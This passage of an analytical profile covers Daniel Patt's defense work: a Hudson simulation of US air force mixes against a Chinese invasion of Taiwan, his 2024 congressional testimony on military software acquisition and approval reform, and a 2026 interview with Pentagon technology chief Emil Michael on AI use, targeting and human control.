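Walton and Patt used the model to compare forces, not to predict the outcome of a war, and some of its comparisons are firmer than others. The larger traditional force failed by only 19 shiploads. Since 341 is an average over 1,000 runs, that force may well have stopped the landing in some of them. They call the threshold a benchmark and acknowledge that China's win was narrow even against the baseline. The difference between 341 and 139 is much harder to attribute to their choice of threshold.

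The simulation also put the second force at a disadvantage by leaving out the effect of readiness on how well crews and aircraft perform. About $21 billion of that force's extra money goes to flying hours and spare parts, so the simulation is a better test of buying more aircraft than of the full $100 billion package. It left out the benefits of the balanced force's readiness spending, extra munitions and new tankers as well.

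All four forces fly from the same 40 airfields, including some in Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, so the results depend on allied governments granting access. The results also depend on fuel. Walton and Patt warned that unless the Pentagon fixes its weak system for storing and delivering fuel in the Pacific, it should expect to lose, regardless of any other changes it makes.

They also tested the balanced force against a stronger China. With 50 percent more missiles and launchers, China landed 149 shiploads, only 10 more than before. With 50 percent more ships, it landed 350 and won, the only test they list in which the balanced force failed. China has a huge merchant fleet, so this is a serious possibility, although gathering more ships would probably give the United States more warning.

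The report closes with replies to three possible objections. The first is that the Air Force should stick to aircraft, and Walton and Patt reply that it already operates nuclear missiles from the ground. The second is that it should buy more of the aircraft it already plans to buy, which they reject based on the simulation. The third is that it should sideline fighters and tankers in favor of bombers and ground units. When they cut the core force considerably in the simulation, the United States lost, because bombers need tankers to reach the fight and fighters to protect them. This is a change of emphasis from September 2025, when Clark and Patt called for a smaller core force. The balanced force keeps all of the baseline's fighters and tankers, and only the budget-neutral version makes cuts.

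Another wargame supports the report's diagnosis. In it, the Air Force on its current path could not repel a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. The Mitchell Institute, a research group within the Air & Space Forces Association, ran the game with about 60 participants, and Gunzinger and Penney (2026) describe it in *Rebuilding America's Air Force*. The two projects are not fully independent, since Walton and Patt thank Mark Gunzinger for supporting earlier work that shaped the framing of theirs. The result also does not by itself support Hudson's remedy.

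The Air Force had already moved partway toward that remedy. In 2024 it published a design with three "mission areas", on which Hudson based its edge, pulse and core forces. But the Air Force still wants a large fighter fleet. In October 2026 it called for 1,509 combat-coded fighters (those assigned to fighting units) by 2035 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035*). Walton and Patt had ranked additional fighters last among their funding priorities.

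## Advice on defense software and AI

The forces that Patt and Clark proposed would need software to regroup at short notice. Patt has also advised the Pentagon on how to buy that software and keep it current. He gave this advice to Congress on 13 March 2024, when he testified before the House Armed Services subcommittee that covers cyber and information technology. In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), he wrote, "We can't lead in AI if we don't get software right," and argued that the military has to be good at installing and updating software before it can use any kind of AI.

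### Fluid and frozen software

Patt had explained part of the reasoning a year earlier in *Software Defines Tactics* (Weiss and Patt, 2023), written with Jason Weiss, a former chief software officer of the Defense Department. AI models learn from data, and digital data comes from software. A finished model has to run inside other software, and its developers need results from the field to check and correct it. Weiss and Patt concluded that a military pursuing AI while neglecting its ordinary software will get limited returns.

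In the testimony, Patt described software as either "fluid" or "frozen". He compared fluid software to wet clay, since programmers are still working on it and can add features or fix bugs. It freezes once they compile it (turn their code into a form a machine can run) and deploy it. The deployed program works only on certain hardware and is no longer connected to the source code and tools that produced it. Its makers can still replace it with a new version, so the key measure is how long that takes.

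Patt's example of doing this badly was the F-35 fighter, where a new block of core software can take years to plan, test and deliver. In a later memo he traced the delay to early decisions to get more performance from a tightly integrated design, which also made the software hard to change.

Weiss preferred a successful example. When Russia jammed the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine, SpaceX restored service within hours by changing its software, without new satellites. He told this story in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon not prepared for software updates at the speed of war* (2022), which previewed a long report that he and Patt had written for Hudson. The report has the same title as their 2023 article. Patt's testimony dates the report to December 2020, but the preview appeared on the day the report was published, in December 2022.

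*Software Defines Tactics* is a handbook for the officials who buy military software, and it connects this work to Patt's writing on force design. Weiss and Patt expected the advantage in future wars to come less from having robots or AI than from using them well and changing tactics quickly. They thought the Pentagon's budget process made that difficult. The process fixes major decisions as much as eight years ahead, according to Breaking Defense, and Weiss said nobody can predict what software will be like by then.

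### The Excalibur figures

To show how quickly an enemy adapts, Patt told Congress that Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it but only 6 percent after six weeks, because Russia had adjusted its jamming. In a footnote, he credited his Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London.

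*Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) gives the same two percentages but not the six weeks, and dates the 6 percent to August 2023, during Ukraine's counteroffensive. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described in a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal reprinted, put the rate above 50 percent in early 2023 and below 10 percent several months later. The assessments included the caveats that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed.

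Good evidence supports the collapse, but it seems to have taken months, and six weeks may describe its steepest part. Patt repeated the six-week figure later that month in a memo with Ellen Lord, a former Pentagon acquisition chief who had testified alongside him.

Excalibur is also an imperfect example of a software problem. Ukraine's experience with air-dropped JDAM bombs fits his argument better. According to the same assessments, their accuracy fell within weeks of their introduction in February 2023. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved systems in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a low in July. Even so, it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs. But some weapons resist jamming because of their hardware, and a software update can't add a missing sensor. Britain's Storm Shadow missile, for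 example, has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map.

Patt also said that drone units in Ukraine with their own programmers had about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that waited for a company to make changes struggled to reach 20 percent. He did not define efficiency, and the units with programmers may also have had better pilots or equipment.

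### Approvals, hiring and interfaces

Patt's first remedy concerned the authority to operate (ATO), the security approval that software needs before it can run on a US defense network. Approval can take months or years, and the software may be out of date by then. Offices also don't have to accept each other's approvals, so a company may have to repeat the process for each network. Companies that already have an approval have an advantage over smaller competitors that lack the money to wait.

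Patt proposed a continuous authority to operate, in which officials approve a team's process for writing, testing and monitoring software instead of reviewing one version at one time. The team can then release updates as it finishes them. He also wanted offices to share approvals, which the Pentagon calls reciprocity.

Some officials already approved systems much faster than others. In *Compiling Advantage*, Lord and Patt reported that the authorizing official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office had completed more than 2,000 approvals, typically in six weeks instead of the usual 12 months. Some officials at another defense agency could approve only 12 systems a year. Lord and Patt wanted the fastest officials to train the rest, and the department to record how long each one took.

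His second remedy was to hire technical experts for fixed terms. "You can outsource the coding, but you can't outsource all of the thinking," he told Congress. The department had too few people who could judge a contractor's design, and hiring a highly qualified candidate often took six to eight months, even with the support of an agency's leaders. Patt had served a fixed term at DARPA and thought the deadline pushed people to get something done. At Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, experts on temporary assignments spotted a design error and saved the project millions of dollars, according to Lord and Patt. But people on short terms may leave before a system is finished, as Patt did with ALIAS, Tern and Gremlins.

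The third remedy was to publish software interfaces. An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to request data or an action from another. Patt thought the Pentagon sometimes tried to own all of a system's source code when it would do better to obtain the interfaces. With the interfaces, a second company can connect a new tool or replace an old part without rebuilding the whole system.

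Mosaic Warfare depends on such connections because its units have to work together in unplanned combinations. Weiss and Patt warned that joining military software is "closer to organ transplant than playing building blocks", so publishing an interface is only a start. A 2021 defense law called for central repositories of interfaces, but Patt testified that the Pentagon had never set them up. He also wanted catalogs of the department's data, partly so that companies could develop AI for military tasks.

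Lord and Patt also recommended changing the budget rules. When one Pentagon accounting system needed a patch, financial managers and lawyers had to work out which parts were upgrades and which were maintenance, because each was paid for from a different fund. The distinction meant nothing to the programmers, and it delayed the work.

Patt has business interests close to this advice through his work for the defense company STR and the investment firm Thomas H. Lee Partners. Faster approvals and open interfaces would make it easier for technology companies to sell to the Pentagon, which could benefit STR or companies that Thomas H. Lee Partners backs. His testimony mentions STR but not the investment firm, and his Hudson Institute biography does not say when he began working with either. He supported his criticisms of the department's outdated software practices and shortage of developers by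 citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and does not share those business ties.

### Would faster approval weaken security?

Slow approval gives reviewers a chance to catch flaws that a hurried team missed, and a second office may notice something the first overlooked. If every office accepts the same approval, one bad decision can affect all of them.

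Patt argued that the existing approval process protects less than it appears to because it checks software at a single moment. He cited a Pentagon memo acknowledging that the department falls short in monitoring risk after approval. A program can therefore become vulnerable while its paperwork remains in order. In their memo, Lord and Patt recommended automated tests on every change, security checks throughout development and monitoring after release. They wanted officials to manage risk instead of trying to eliminate it, and to weigh the danger of an update against the danger of going without it. Weiss and Patt had also recommended dividing software into defensible sections, so that an intruder who gets into one does not control the rest.

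This is a strong answer for security patches, because a delayed patch leaves a known hole open. AI has made such delays more dangerous. In Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the transcript of a public event, the Pentagon's technology chief said the newest models could find vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's networks, and that the department also had to worry about attackers using them. At the same event, Joe Kochan, who runs an industry consortium for wireless technology, said he had heard of a military unit that bypassed the cybersecurity rules and put a Starlink terminal on a vehicle to get its job done. His account is secondhand, but it illustrates how slow procedures can lead people to avoid security checks altogether.

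The answer is weaker for new features, especially in weapons. Automated tests catch only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for, and a battlefield produces others. In 2024 William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said an adapted weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming. He said troops fighting for their lives will try a weapon like that three times and then throw it aside. Lord and Patt's best numbers also measure only speed. They do not show how many of the 2,000 approved programs later had a security failure, or how that compares with programs that went through the slower process.

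### What the Pentagon has taken up

Parts of the military had begun working this way before Patt testified. In fiscal year 2023 the Navy for the first time installed a major program's software on a ship over the air, and it sent an update weeks later. The Army issued a policy in the week of the hearing that favored short statements of what users need over detailed specifications. But only about 50 efforts across the department were using the special software acquisition route that Lord had helped create.

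Later progress is clearest on access to data. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told the same subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office was turning an existing data system into a "War Data Platform" for combat and intelligence users. He said the platform had opened two-way sharing of important logistics and personnel data during the war with Iran. That meets part of Patt's request, although Stanley did not mention public catalogs or repositories of interfaces.

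Stanley also said his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days, which helped it bring in engineers. This addresses the shortage of talent, but through contracts rather than the fixed-term government jobs Patt recommended. Stanley did not discuss the authority to operate, but this is little evidence of whether approvals have improved, since the department's chief information officer has a large role in them.

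It is also hard to credit Patt with any of these changes because the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had made several of the same recommendations years earlier.

### The 2026 conversation with Emil Michael

On 12 June 2026 Patt interviewed Emil Michael at Hudson. Michael, a former Uber executive, is the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Patt mostly asked questions, which show what he thought worth raising but not always what he believed.

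Patt disagreed with Michael on one point. Michael had said the previous administration had no AI strategy that it applied. "I challenge you on that," Patt replied, adding that he had printed out and read the strategy, and that there had been others before it. He agreed that the new strategy was different because it was much shorter and built around projects. Michael then narrowed his claim, saying his predecessors had lacked "an action plan". As evidence, he said only 80,000 people in the department had used its AI tools in December 2025, compared with 1.5 million by June.

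Patt asked about the risks of that growth, citing hallucinations (false statements that AI models can present as fact) and asking how engaged employees would be "if they're just outsourcing it to the model". Michael pointed to training and written policies and compared the tools to a web browser, but he did not answer the question about engagement. Patt had good reason to ask it, since players in his own 2020 wargames had tended to approve the software's plans without much thought.

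On targeting, Patt said "you really have to think a lot harder about risk". Michael replied that people draw up target lists without AI, which might then help choose the best time to strike. He later said the department was at a very early stage and was using AI mainly to remove drudgery. A month earlier, Stanley had described a larger role, telling Congress that AI and data systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. Patt did not bring up these figures. Michael's and Stanley's accounts can both be true if people still choose the targets, but at the pace Stanley described they may have little time to check each one.

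He also asked about the department's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Patt said these limits would sound "pretty reasonable" to the average American, and asked for the department's side. Michael said the military does not conduct domestic surveillance. On weapons, he described a laser defending a base against thousands of drones, and an interceptor that might have to stop a hypersonic missile before a human could react. Patt summarized Michael's view, that the law and the democratic process should set the limits rather than a private company, without saying whether he agreed.

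### Human control and AI risk

Patt came closest to giving his own view of automation in war near the end of the event. A reporter asked how the department would protect civilians given its heavy use of AI, and Michael described routine work such as preparing orders and moving supplies. Patt called this "almost a little disappointing" and said he would like to imagine a "more sci-fi future" with much of it automated. The remark was lighthearted, and he did not say that software should choose targets or fire weapons.

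In his written work, people continue to make decisions alongside software. In the 2022 report, Weiss and Patt expected software to "bind together human decision-makers and automation support". They wanted the United States to gain an advantage from distributed decision-making and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. In the 2020 study of Mosaic Warfare, a human commander sets the tasks and chooses among the software's plans.

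These descriptions cover how people and software would share the work but don't specify which decisions a person must always make. The warnings in Patt's 2024 testimony are about the United States adapting too slowly and falling behind its rivals. The testimony also doesn't specify which decisions must stay with people, and it doesn't discuss autonomous weapons or the possibility that people could lose control of AI.
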